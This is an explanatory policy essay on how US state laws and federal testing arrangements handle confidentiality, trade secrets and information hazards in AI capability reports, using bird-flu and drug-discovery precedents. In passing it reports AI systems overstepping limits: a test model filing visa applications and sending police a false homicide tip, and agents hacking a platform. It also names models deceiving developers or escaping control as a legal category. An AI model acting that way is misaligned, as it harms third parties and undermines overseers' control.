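# Confidentiality, trade secrets and information hazards in AI capability reports to government

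## What do AI developers tell governments about dangerous capabilities, and who wants to read it?

An AI capability report informs a government about what an AI model can do that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. The companies that build the most powerful models now regularly give governments this information, partly because US state law requires it and partly by agreement. A single report can contain details that rivals would copy, details that criminals would use, and facts that citizens need to judge how the company or the government is handling the danger. Confidentiality rules determine who may read each kind of information.

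US state laws target *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, which develop such models and belong to corporate groups that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Both definitions come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer on the law, no other state had yet passed a statute specifically on frontier AI.

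A *public records law* lets anyone ask a public body for its documents; the best known is the federal Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA. An *exemption* is a rule that lets or requires the body to refuse. *Redaction* means removing part of a document before releasing it. A *trade secret* is information that has economic value because outsiders do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An *information hazard*, a term from philosophy rather than law, is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Trade secrets and information hazards overlap only partly. A plan for buying computer chips can be a trade secret whose leak would hurt only its owner, while a method for making a virus spread more easily is hazardous even if no company owns it.

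### Four routes to a government

Officials get some information about capabilities from documents that developers publish. California requires large frontier developers to post a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do if they find one. With each new frontier model, they must also post a *transparency report*, which summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,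 or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The public gets summaries but sees little of the testing itself. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers disclose more about their tests.

A developer has to issue a transparency report only when it releases a model. For models used inside the company, California requires large frontier developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use only to the state, through the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, but amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Frontier developers of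 any size must also report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for both kinds of filing. New York's and Illinois's own laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Both California filings can be short. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from internal use. Legislators prescribed no contents for the risk summary. A developer can probably comply by filing two accurate paragraphs, with no scores or transcripts. A developer that files nothing faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

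Developers hand over far more technical material when they let government scientists test a model before release. In the United States, the testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that the administration renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreements with it, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers could see how the model behaved without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies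 taking part.

All of this is voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that companies have no legal duty to heed the centre. The federal framework for pre-release testing, which the White House finalised by August 2026 but has not published, is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that a company need not release the results or even disclose that it took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did disclose its participation for its Astra model. Companies can also stop participating. Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports in September 2026 that the two companies would keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI. Kelly counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

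Investigators can demand information that AI developers have not volunteered. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. That is much longer than the response California expects in an incident report. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, as part of what Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* calls a broader probe into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models.

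Developers' standing legal duties lead them to give governments summaries, and they provide most of the technical detail either voluntarily or when the government compels them. This matters for confidentiality because California's statutory exemption expressly protects the summaries, while different rules cover a test log at CAISI or a transcript in the FTC's files.

### What a model could do, and what has happened

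A capability report covers what a model could do, such as a finding by testers that it can plan a break-in. If the model does break into something, that belongs in an incident report, which covers events that have already happened.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave federal officials a good example of an incident. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said the department had processed none of the applications and nobody had hacked its systems. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip.

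On the facts that Curi and colleagues give, the visa applications probably would not count as a critical safety incident under California's law. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm. They cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) that causes death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that does the same, and a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth requires no actual harm, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

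The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump had set up days earlier, declared that notifying the government of such incidents "is not optional", but they named no penalty. It is doubtful that developers have a legal duty to report, since the task force's charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, proposes examining whether they should. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration. The reporting channel did not exist yet either. In mid-October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), a Pentagon official on the task force was responsible for building a system to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that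 get a model past its safeguards).

Legislators often protect the two kinds of report together. A single clause of the California statute exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and certain whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. The California Legislature justified all three exemptions on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety "or compromise the response to an incident". The point about response makes sense while an incident is under way, but it has little bearing on a finding that a model could help with a weapon, because there may be nothing yet to respond to. The case for publicity also differs. The task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" about its incidents, but it is hard to imagine officials asking for that with the transcripts of a bioweapons test.

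The two overlap somewhat, because an incident is also evidence of capability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and anyone who read about it learned something about what those agents could do.

### An invented report in six parts

Suppose, as a purely invented case, that a large frontier developer finds in testing that its newest model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It writes this up for a government in six parts:

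- (A) a statement that the model has crossed a danger threshold, which the developer had set in advance;
- (B) the model's test scores;
- (C) the design of the tests, and how the staff drew the capability out of the model;
- (D) transcripts of what the model answered;
- (E) weaknesses in the model's safeguards and in the developer's own security;
- (F) the computing power and the methods that went into training the model.

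The case is invented, but the worry is current. In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had stopped several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

California's law requires a developer to file far less than all six parts. If the developer releases the model, it must summarise its assessment and the results in its public transparency report. That summary covers (A) and some of (B), minus anything the developer may lawfully redact. If the developer keeps the model in-house, it only has to send Cal OES a summary of its assessments of risk from its own use of the model. It could argue that the danger here comes from outsiders asking the model for help, and that a model outsiders can't use doesn't pose that risk. The finding might therefore not appear in the filing for unreleased models.

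Parts (C) to (F) would reach officials through testers or investigators, or because the developer chose to send them. Testers who receive a model with its safeguards off can produce their own versions of (B), (C) and (D) without asking the developer for them. It is unclear to outsiders whether the federal framework extends to biology. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing hacking capabilities, but the centre's agreements with developers cover national security risks more broadly.

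### Who would read it, and for what

A competitor would read (F) first, because it would otherwise have to develop the training methods at its own expense. (C) might also save it some work, since techniques for drawing out a hidden capability can be useful in building ordinary products. It could learn from the scores in (B) how far ahead or behind it is.

Attackers want (E), which shows where the safeguards and the company's defences are weak, and (D), which may contain the dangerous answers themselves, but they have little use for a score. Foreign states want what competitors and attackers want, and also want to know what the US government has found out and how worried it is. In October 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI leadership against misuse of the technology by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged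 in fraud, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Journalists may value the date on (A) most, because it establishes when the company knew and when it told the government. Researchers need (B) and (C) together, because a score means little to someone who cannot see the test, and a flawed test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

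Legislators want to know whether their laws work and whether agencies act on what they receive, but currently have trouble finding out. CAISI published assessments of models until the administration stopped it in June 2026, Transformer reported. By August, members of Congress were asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

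Finally, plaintiffs look for proof that a company knew of a danger. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* noted that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026. In a suit over harm done by a model, (A) and (E) would amount to a dated admission that the company knew of the danger and of the gaps in its safeguards. Company lawyers can foresee this, which gives the company a reason to write less.

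Several of these readers want the same pages. An attacker reads (E) to find weaknesses to exploit, a researcher reads it to learn whether the safeguards work, and a plaintiff reads it to show negligence. A rule that classifies whole reports as public or secret will therefore serve some of these readers badly, whether a report is published or withheld.

The developer has a commercial interest in secrecy, which is strongest for (F). The public has a security interest in keeping dangerous details from people who would use them, which is strongest for (D) and (E). The public also has an interest in checking up on those who hold the information, which requires at least (A). Commercial and security interests are often reasons for the same redaction, so it is difficult for an outsider to tell which one motivated it.

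The right to check covers the state as well as the company. If officials learn of (A) and do nothing, a confidential report hides their inaction along with the developer's secrets. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group that asked the White House to release its testing framework, told CBS News that the public "has a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". Two former officials said that the administration had asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics then told the Associated Press they worried that someone could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Because the assessments are unpublished, outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

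## What in a capability report would be dangerous if it got out?

Some parts of a capability report could help someone do serious harm, while others would only embarrass the developer or help its rivals. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), helps to tell them apart. It classifies information hazards by how the information travels, and four of its categories fit a capability report.

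A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the invented report about a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, the transcripts (D) are the clearest example, because they may contain correct answers to questions about making such a weapon.

An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it, as in Bostrom's example of the nuclear bomb. The statement that the model has crossed a danger threshold (A) has this effect slightly, because a would-be attacker learns from it that an AI model can give this kind of help and that looking for it might be worthwhile.

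An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility, even if everything about it is already public. Attackers have many options and must work out which are worth pursuing. If the developer breaks its test scores (B) down by task, and the model does far better on one stage of weapon-making than on the rest, the breakdown could save an attacker some of that work.

A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom mentions a firm's processes, which a competitor may copy. The account of how staff drew the capability out of the model (C) is a template because someone could repeat the procedure on a different model, including one with no safeguards.

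Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a page were blacked out under a heading that names a pathogen, readers could still tell which pathogen interested the testers, so an official redacting the report would have to remove the heading too.

Bostrom also sorted hazards by their effects, but these categories are too broad to serve as a rule for secrecy. They include "intellectual property hazard", where a rival obtains a firm's know-how, and "embarrassment hazard", where embarrassing facts damage a reputation. A developer could therefore truthfully describe almost any unwelcome page as an information hazard. Suppose the section on weaknesses (E) shows that managers ignored a warning for six months. Once the company had fixed the problem, publishing this would hurt its reputation but wouldn't help anyone attack it.

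Bostrom himself observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, but he doesn't dismiss embarrassment as a harm. He cites a study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee that found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. Safety staff might likewise leave their doubts out of a report if they expected to see them in a newspaper. This is a reasonable argument for protecting candid discussion, but it has nothing to do with weapons. A developer that claims a safety hazard should be able to explain who outside the company would be in danger, and how.

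### The bird flu papers

Biologists argued publicly about this kind of sorting in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each found mutations that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed 59% of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, how much of the work the journals should print.

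On 20 December 2011 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the statement. The advice was unanimous but not binding. Board members later wrote in *Science* that such a recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences.

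The board wanted the main finding published despite the risk, because governments could then prepare for a pandemic. Before this research, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals, so the finding was an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and potentially a serious one. Members objected only to publishing how the researchers had reached it.

Withholding the route made defenders' work harder, because laboratories that track flu in birds could watch for the mutations only if someone told them which ones to look for. The government said it was working on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. Three months later the board was still calling for a way to do this, and noted that many of the unresolved questions were legal.

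By then the board had changed its position. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), from its meeting of 29–30 March, records a unanimous recommendation to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority judged that the data were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Unpublished evidence from the field also suggested to them that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and they worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be censoring useful health information.

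The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was still immediately enabling. They also doubted that defenders would gain much from it soon, since existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. One of them, Michael Osterholm, said the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

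In April 2012, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it later that month (CIDRAP News, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that the revisions concerned matters such as the findings' importance for public health, rather than the experimental details.

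In December the experts unanimously supported redaction. By March a two-thirds majority favored publishing even the more contentious paper, though the experiments had not changed. I take this as evidence that hazard grades can be fragile.

Even reviewers who had the full manuscripts needed the authors to clarify their results, which the authors did at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012. Readers who had only the conclusions could not have spotted the misunderstandings. Similarly, outsiders who learn from an AI report only that a model crossed a threshold cannot tell whether the test was flawed.

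### A drug-discovery model turned to poisons

A decade later, a small company in North Carolina had to make a similar decision about its own AI model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for new medicines, and a Swiss government laboratory, Spiez, invited it to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. For the talk, the staff took a model that normally avoids toxic molecules and changed it to favor them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

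Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. One of the co-authors was an academic at King's College London, whose *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

The authors published the idea and the headline result but withheld details of their approach, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins recalls in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the team had already been careful about what it shared, and that the journal and reviewers then asked it to redact much of what remained. The company also said it would never share the molecules, but people still emailed to ask for them.

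It is hard to tell how much protection this gave. Ekins stresses that the team used data and software that anyone can get, so a skilled chemist who read about the idea might have been able to do something similar without the missing details. The list of molecules, by contrast, did not exist anywhere else. But the team had not made or tested any of the molecules, or looked into whether some of the new ones could be synthesised.

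That left room for doubt about the danger. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that regulation could be premature unless someone showed that the technology could readily help weapons development. Outsiders could not determine this from the published paper. The most direct test would have been to make the molecules, which would have been far more dangerous than publishing.

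The publicity did reach defenders. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins lists contacts with the White House, the FBI and an international chemical weapons workshop. He still asks whether the paper should have been published at all. According to the slides, the journal released it by accident, before telling its authors. The mistake mattered less than it might have because they had already removed the sensitive details.

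### Grading the six parts

The NSABB's standard in 2012 began from a presumption of openness. It favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. Four questions make this standard easier to apply to a capability report:

- Who could use this part to cause harm?
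- What would it give them that they could not already find?
- How much would it shorten their path?
- How much would defenders lose if the developer or the government withheld it?

Defenders here include public health officials, security teams, other AI developers, and researchers who check whether the tests are sound. The grades below are judgements about the invented report, and grades for a real report could differ.

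| Part | Who could misuse it | What it adds for them | How far it shortens their path | What defenders lose without it | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: threshold statement | Anyone choosing a tool | Confirmation that the model can help | Barely | A warning to prepare | Low |
| B: scores | Anyone choosing a tool or method | The model's strongest tasks | Slightly | Comparisons between models | Low for totals, medium by task |
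| C: test design and elicitation | Skilled people with access to a model | Expert questions and a procedure to copy | Considerably | The means to check the result | Medium for the outline, high for the details |
| D: transcripts | Anyone able to follow the answers | Answers that safeguards would block | Most of all | Little, except for specialist reviewers | Very high |
| E: weaknesses | Hackers and foreign states | Gaps that the developer has not closed | A great deal, until repair | Warning of flaws they may share | High, then falling |
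| F: computing power and training methods | States and well-funded laboratories | Methods for building a similar model | A lot, for very few people | Little in the short term | Medium |

Someone who reads the threshold statement (A) still has to gain access to the model, get past its safeguards and know what to ask. The transcripts (D) may remove all three obstacles, because they already contain the answers. An attacker with the test methods (C) still needs a model, but good test questions reflect an expert's understanding of which problems are hard, and the elicitation procedure may work on other models. A government could therefore publish the threshold statement while restricting the methods and transcripts.

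Knowing that a model has crossed a threshold is also useful to defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a biosafety threshold as the point at which a model's capabilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. Citizens who know that a model has crossed it can ask whether the developer has done further assessment or strengthened its safeguards. The crossing may not stay secret for long anyway. If a developer announces that each of its models is below the threshold and then says nothing about the next one, people will suspect that the new model has crossed it.

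A gets a low grade only if the statement stays general. "The model gives expert-level help with biological weapons" is much safer than a sentence that identifies a new way to make them. An overall score reveals less than a breakdown by task, although researchers need some breakdown to understand what the model can do.

The case for keeping the transcripts secret is strongest when the model's safeguards work, because publication would release answers that the safeguards block. Publication would add less danger if people could get the same answers from a model that anyone can download. Specialists still need to read the transcripts, since a fluent answer may be wrong and a grader who misses the error will overstate the risk. The public would gain little from seeing the answers. A report on nuclear weapons would also raise a legal problem, because US law restricts much information about such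 weapons from the moment someone creates it.

The case for giving defenders details is strongest for the section on weaknesses (E). Another developer may have the same gap in its safeguards and cannot close it without knowing what it is. Publishing the gap while it is still open would also inform attackers, so it makes sense to first tell the people who can fix it. The hazard falls once the gap is fixed, unless the same attack still works on other models. A developer that wants to keep an old, fixed weakness secret may well be trying to avoid embarrassment.

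The grade for training methods (F) is the least certain. A state with enough computing power could use these methods to build an equally capable model with no safeguards. Most criminals could do nothing with them, and they contain no instructions for making a weapon. Trade secret law governs whether the developer's commercial reasons for secrecy justify redacting them.

### What the industry's own guidance would publish

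AI developers have agreed on some of this among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include developers of frontier models, sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). Developers can publish the least restricted tier, which includes the question a test was meant to answer. The middle tier, which they would share with trusted experts, covers full descriptions of how an attack might unfold, in-depth test methods and detailed analysis of the results. The most restricted tier covers specific model vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets.

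These tiers largely match the grades above. The threshold statement and overall scores would be public, the test methods would go to trusted experts, and unfixed weaknesses would stay private. How the tiers treat training data is harder to assess. Some biological datasets could be dangerous in themselves, but developers also have a commercial interest in hiding what they train on, and their own industry body drew up the tiers.

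The Frontier Model Forum describes its guidelines as general rather than absolute. It recommends publishing high-level findings in most cases, except for findings that confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness in a model. It expects the guidelines to change as models improve and researchers learn more about information and attention hazards. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum publishes its own material on AI and biological threats only after expert review.

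The tiers cover biology and fit cyber tests less well. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the test log is dangerous until the software's maker issues a fix and users install it. After that, the log may be more useful to defenders than to attackers. Chemical tests are closer to biological ones, because a poison can't be fixed the way software can.

Much of what the public learns about these tests comes from *system cards*, also known as model reports, which developers publish alongside new models. STREAM, a reporting standard that outside experts developed in consultation with people from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, lists the information these reports need to include for third parties to review a test meaningfully. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *What do model reports say about their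 ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to find ways developers could make their results easier to understand. All three reports predate STREAM, so a gap in one of them does not mean its developer broke a commitment to follow the standard.

Developers have good reason to keep the questions in a biological test out of a system card, but much less reason to leave out the number of questions, the grading method, how human experts did on the same test, or whether the tested model had its safeguards switched on. None of those facts would help someone make a weapon, and without them an outsider can't tell whether a reassuring score means the model is safe or the test was too easy.

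## Which reports do California, New York and Illinois keep out of public records requests?

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers sort a capability report by its contents, whereas lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois exempted whole documents from public records requests. California officials can refuse a journalist's request for a developer's latest internal-use risk summary (the regular filing about risks from a company's own use of its models), regardless of what it contains. Officials in New York and Illinois can do the same from 1 January 2027.

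California's rules on withholding these reports are in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53. New York's are in section 1422 of its General Business Law, which appears on the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) page. Illinois's are in section 15 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. SB 53 inspired the other two laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's law. Much of the wording is identical.

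California and Illinois send the filings to their emergency management agencies. New York's will go to an oversight office that the state is setting up inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt records | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries; employee reports | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries; employee reports; unredacted audit reports; auditors' papers |
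| Who may read internal-use summaries | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorised to know | Staff of the agency and the attorney general with a specific need to know |
| What officials may pass on | Incident reports and employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| To whom | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
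| Trade secret and security risks before sharing | Officials "shall strongly consider" them | Officials "may consider" them | Officials "shall strongly consider" them |
| Copies that officials pass on | No specific rule | Exempt under New York's records law | No specific rule |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (audits from 2028) |

### What each state exempts

Internal-use risk summaries are the closest of these filings to a capability report. If the developer in the invented bioweapons case used one to tell a state that its unreleased model had crossed a danger threshold (part A), that statement would be exempt from public records requests in all three states.

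California and Illinois also exempt reports from "covered employees", the staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Both states protect these employees from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. The exemption probably protects the employee as much as the company, since a detailed complaint can show who wrote it. New York has no matching exemption because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section. An employee in New York could still report an incident through the channel open to the public, and the state would treat it like any other incident report.

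Only Illinois exempts audit records. From 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. The exemption covers unredacted audit reports, along with the auditor's notes, working papers and anything derived from them, if the emergency agency or the attorney general receives them. The state usually won't receive them, because the developer only has to send it a redacted copy of the report. The exemption would matter if the attorney general obtained the full version some other way, such as in an investigation. In California, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have exempted auditors' reports and developers' safety protocols from the public records law, according to the California Legislature.

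New York and Illinois each made what looks like a drafting mistake. New York exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but that section (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) contains no duty to file them. The duty is in section 1422. New York's drafters may have moved it there from its place in the California text without correcting the cross-reference. The office still has a good argument that the exemption applies, because section 1421 requires developers to describe how they assess internal-use risk, so an assessment could be "pursuant to" it.

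The mistake in the Illinois act is harder to resolve. The act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but Section 30 only explains how the act relates to other laws. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A requester could argue that no employee report is made under Section 30, so the exemption covers nothing. Judges often overlook obvious drafting errors, but they also tend to read exemptions from records laws narrowly. No court has decided the question, because neither state's law is in force yet.

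### Who inside government may read and share the filings

Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict reports about internal use to people with a specific need to know. Illinois applies the same standard to its emergency agency and its attorney general. New York requires only "reasonable" precautions, and people there must be authorised to read the reports but don't have to show a specific need to know. An official could probably meet that test by being on an approved list.

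None of the states sets a separate access limit for incident reports. California's limit applies to "any reports related to internal use", which might include an incident report about a model the developer was using in-house. But the phrase appears in the part of the law about risk summaries, so Cal OES could reasonably apply it only to those.

All three states let officials share incident reports with other parts of government, but only New York expressly lets them share internal-use summaries too. For capability reports, this is probably the most important difference between the three laws. Suppose a developer tells both New York and California that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. New York's office could forward the warning to federal testers. Cal OES has no express power to do so, though it could forward an incident report after the model had broken into a hospital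 network and people had died.

California's law does not forbid Cal OES from sharing the summaries. Officials could argue that a federal biosecurity expert has a specific need to know, and that the law does not reserve access for Cal OES staff. A developer could reply that legislators listed the reports officials may share and left out the summaries. Both arguments are plausible, and a cautious agency lawyer would probably advise against sharing. Illinois has the same gap, although its attorney general can read the summaries directly. Illinois also leaves employee reports off the list of records officials may share, while California includes them.

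California and Illinois officials must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity before they send a report to anyone. New York's officials may consider the same risks but do not have to. The difference is smaller than it appears, because a California official who has strongly considered the risks can still send the whole report. New York's law also suggests reasons that could favour sharing, such as the severity of an incident, continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies, and it requires officials to consider sending reports and summaries to the state's attorney general. None of the three laws requires officials to warn the developer first or gives it a way to object.

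### Whole categories instead of case-by-case judgement

A state agency that refuses a records request ordinarily has to explain why the particular record is exempt. To use the catch-all exemption in California's Public Records Act, the agency must show that the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The act also has a more specific exemption for records of complaints, investigations, intelligence information and security procedures. A 2019 text from the California Legislature, which has since renumbered the act, lists the Office of Emergency Services among the bodies that can use this exemption. Law enforcement agencies still generally had to disclose some facts under it, including a description of any property involved in an incident.

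New York's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and other business records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Agencies can also withhold records if disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety. Illinois also exempts trade secrets and some security records, but its public bodies must prove by clear and convincing evidence that an exemption applies.

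Under these rules, an official would have good grounds to withhold the invented report's transcripts (D) and unfixed weaknesses (E). Training methods (F) might qualify as trade secrets. The official would find it much harder to justify withholding a general statement that the model had crossed a threshold (A), and might have to release that page with the rest blacked out. For filings covered by the new exemptions, nobody has to weigh the public interest, and the agency doesn't have to release the harmless parts.

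There are reasonable arguments for a blanket rule. An emergency agency may not employ anyone who can tell a harmless sentence about virology from a dangerous one, and it would have to make that judgement before a legal deadline. Developers may also write more frankly if they know that nobody can request the document. Refusing every request also avoids a problem Bostrom identified, that attempts to hide something can reveal its value. If Cal OES released most summaries and withheld one, every reader would know which developer had something to hide.

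The required filings can be only a few paragraphs long, which weakens these arguments. If developers file only the minimum, the exemption mostly protects statements like (A), which would do little harm if made public. It protects dangerous material only when a developer files more than it has to. Legislators may have hoped developers would do this, but outsiders can't check whether they do, because the filings are exempt.

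### The reason California had to give

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to the writings of public officials. When legislators limit that right, they must adopt findings that show which interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protecting. In Section 6 of SB 53, the legislature cited risks to public safety and incident response.

The legislature justified the exemption entirely on safety grounds, without citing trade secrets. This was not an oversight, because the same law mentions trade secrets in its clauses on redaction, sharing and annual reports. A developer that defends the secrecy of its filings as protection for its competitive position is therefore relying on an interest that the legislature did not cite for the exemption.

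The finding is also broad. It covers three kinds of document in one sentence and states only that they may contain dangerous information. A summary that truthfully concludes a model poses no serious risk is exempt, and so is one that describes a new way to attack a power grid. In Section 1 of the same law, the legislature found that public trust "would significantly benefit" from access to information about the capabilities of frontier AI. But the main filing that could contain such information about models that stay in-house is exempt.

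California's constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, but SB 53 requires them to interpret the act liberally to carry out its purposes. The constitution prevails over an ordinary statute, so the requester should have the stronger argument when it is unclear whether a record is exempt. No court appears to have decided whether the finding in Section 6 is detailed enough to satisfy the constitution.

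Illinois's act gives no reason for its exemptions. New York's legislators said they intended "to create more transparency", a phrase California also used.

### Where the exemptions run out

California exempts reports that others submit to the state, but the exemption does not mention records that officials write themselves, so the ordinary public records rules should apply to those. An experienced requester would therefore skip the reports and might ask Cal OES for the dates on which each developer filed, the names of the officials who read the filings, and any emails about what to do next.

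Illinois's text supports this reading. The legislature exempted notes and "derivative documents" prepared by the auditor, so it knew how to protect secondary material, but it added no such protection for the emergency agency's own analysis. However, the new entry in Illinois's records law refers to "information" that the AI act exempts, while the AI act itself refers to "records". An official could therefore argue that an email repeating the contents of an exempt report contains exempt information.

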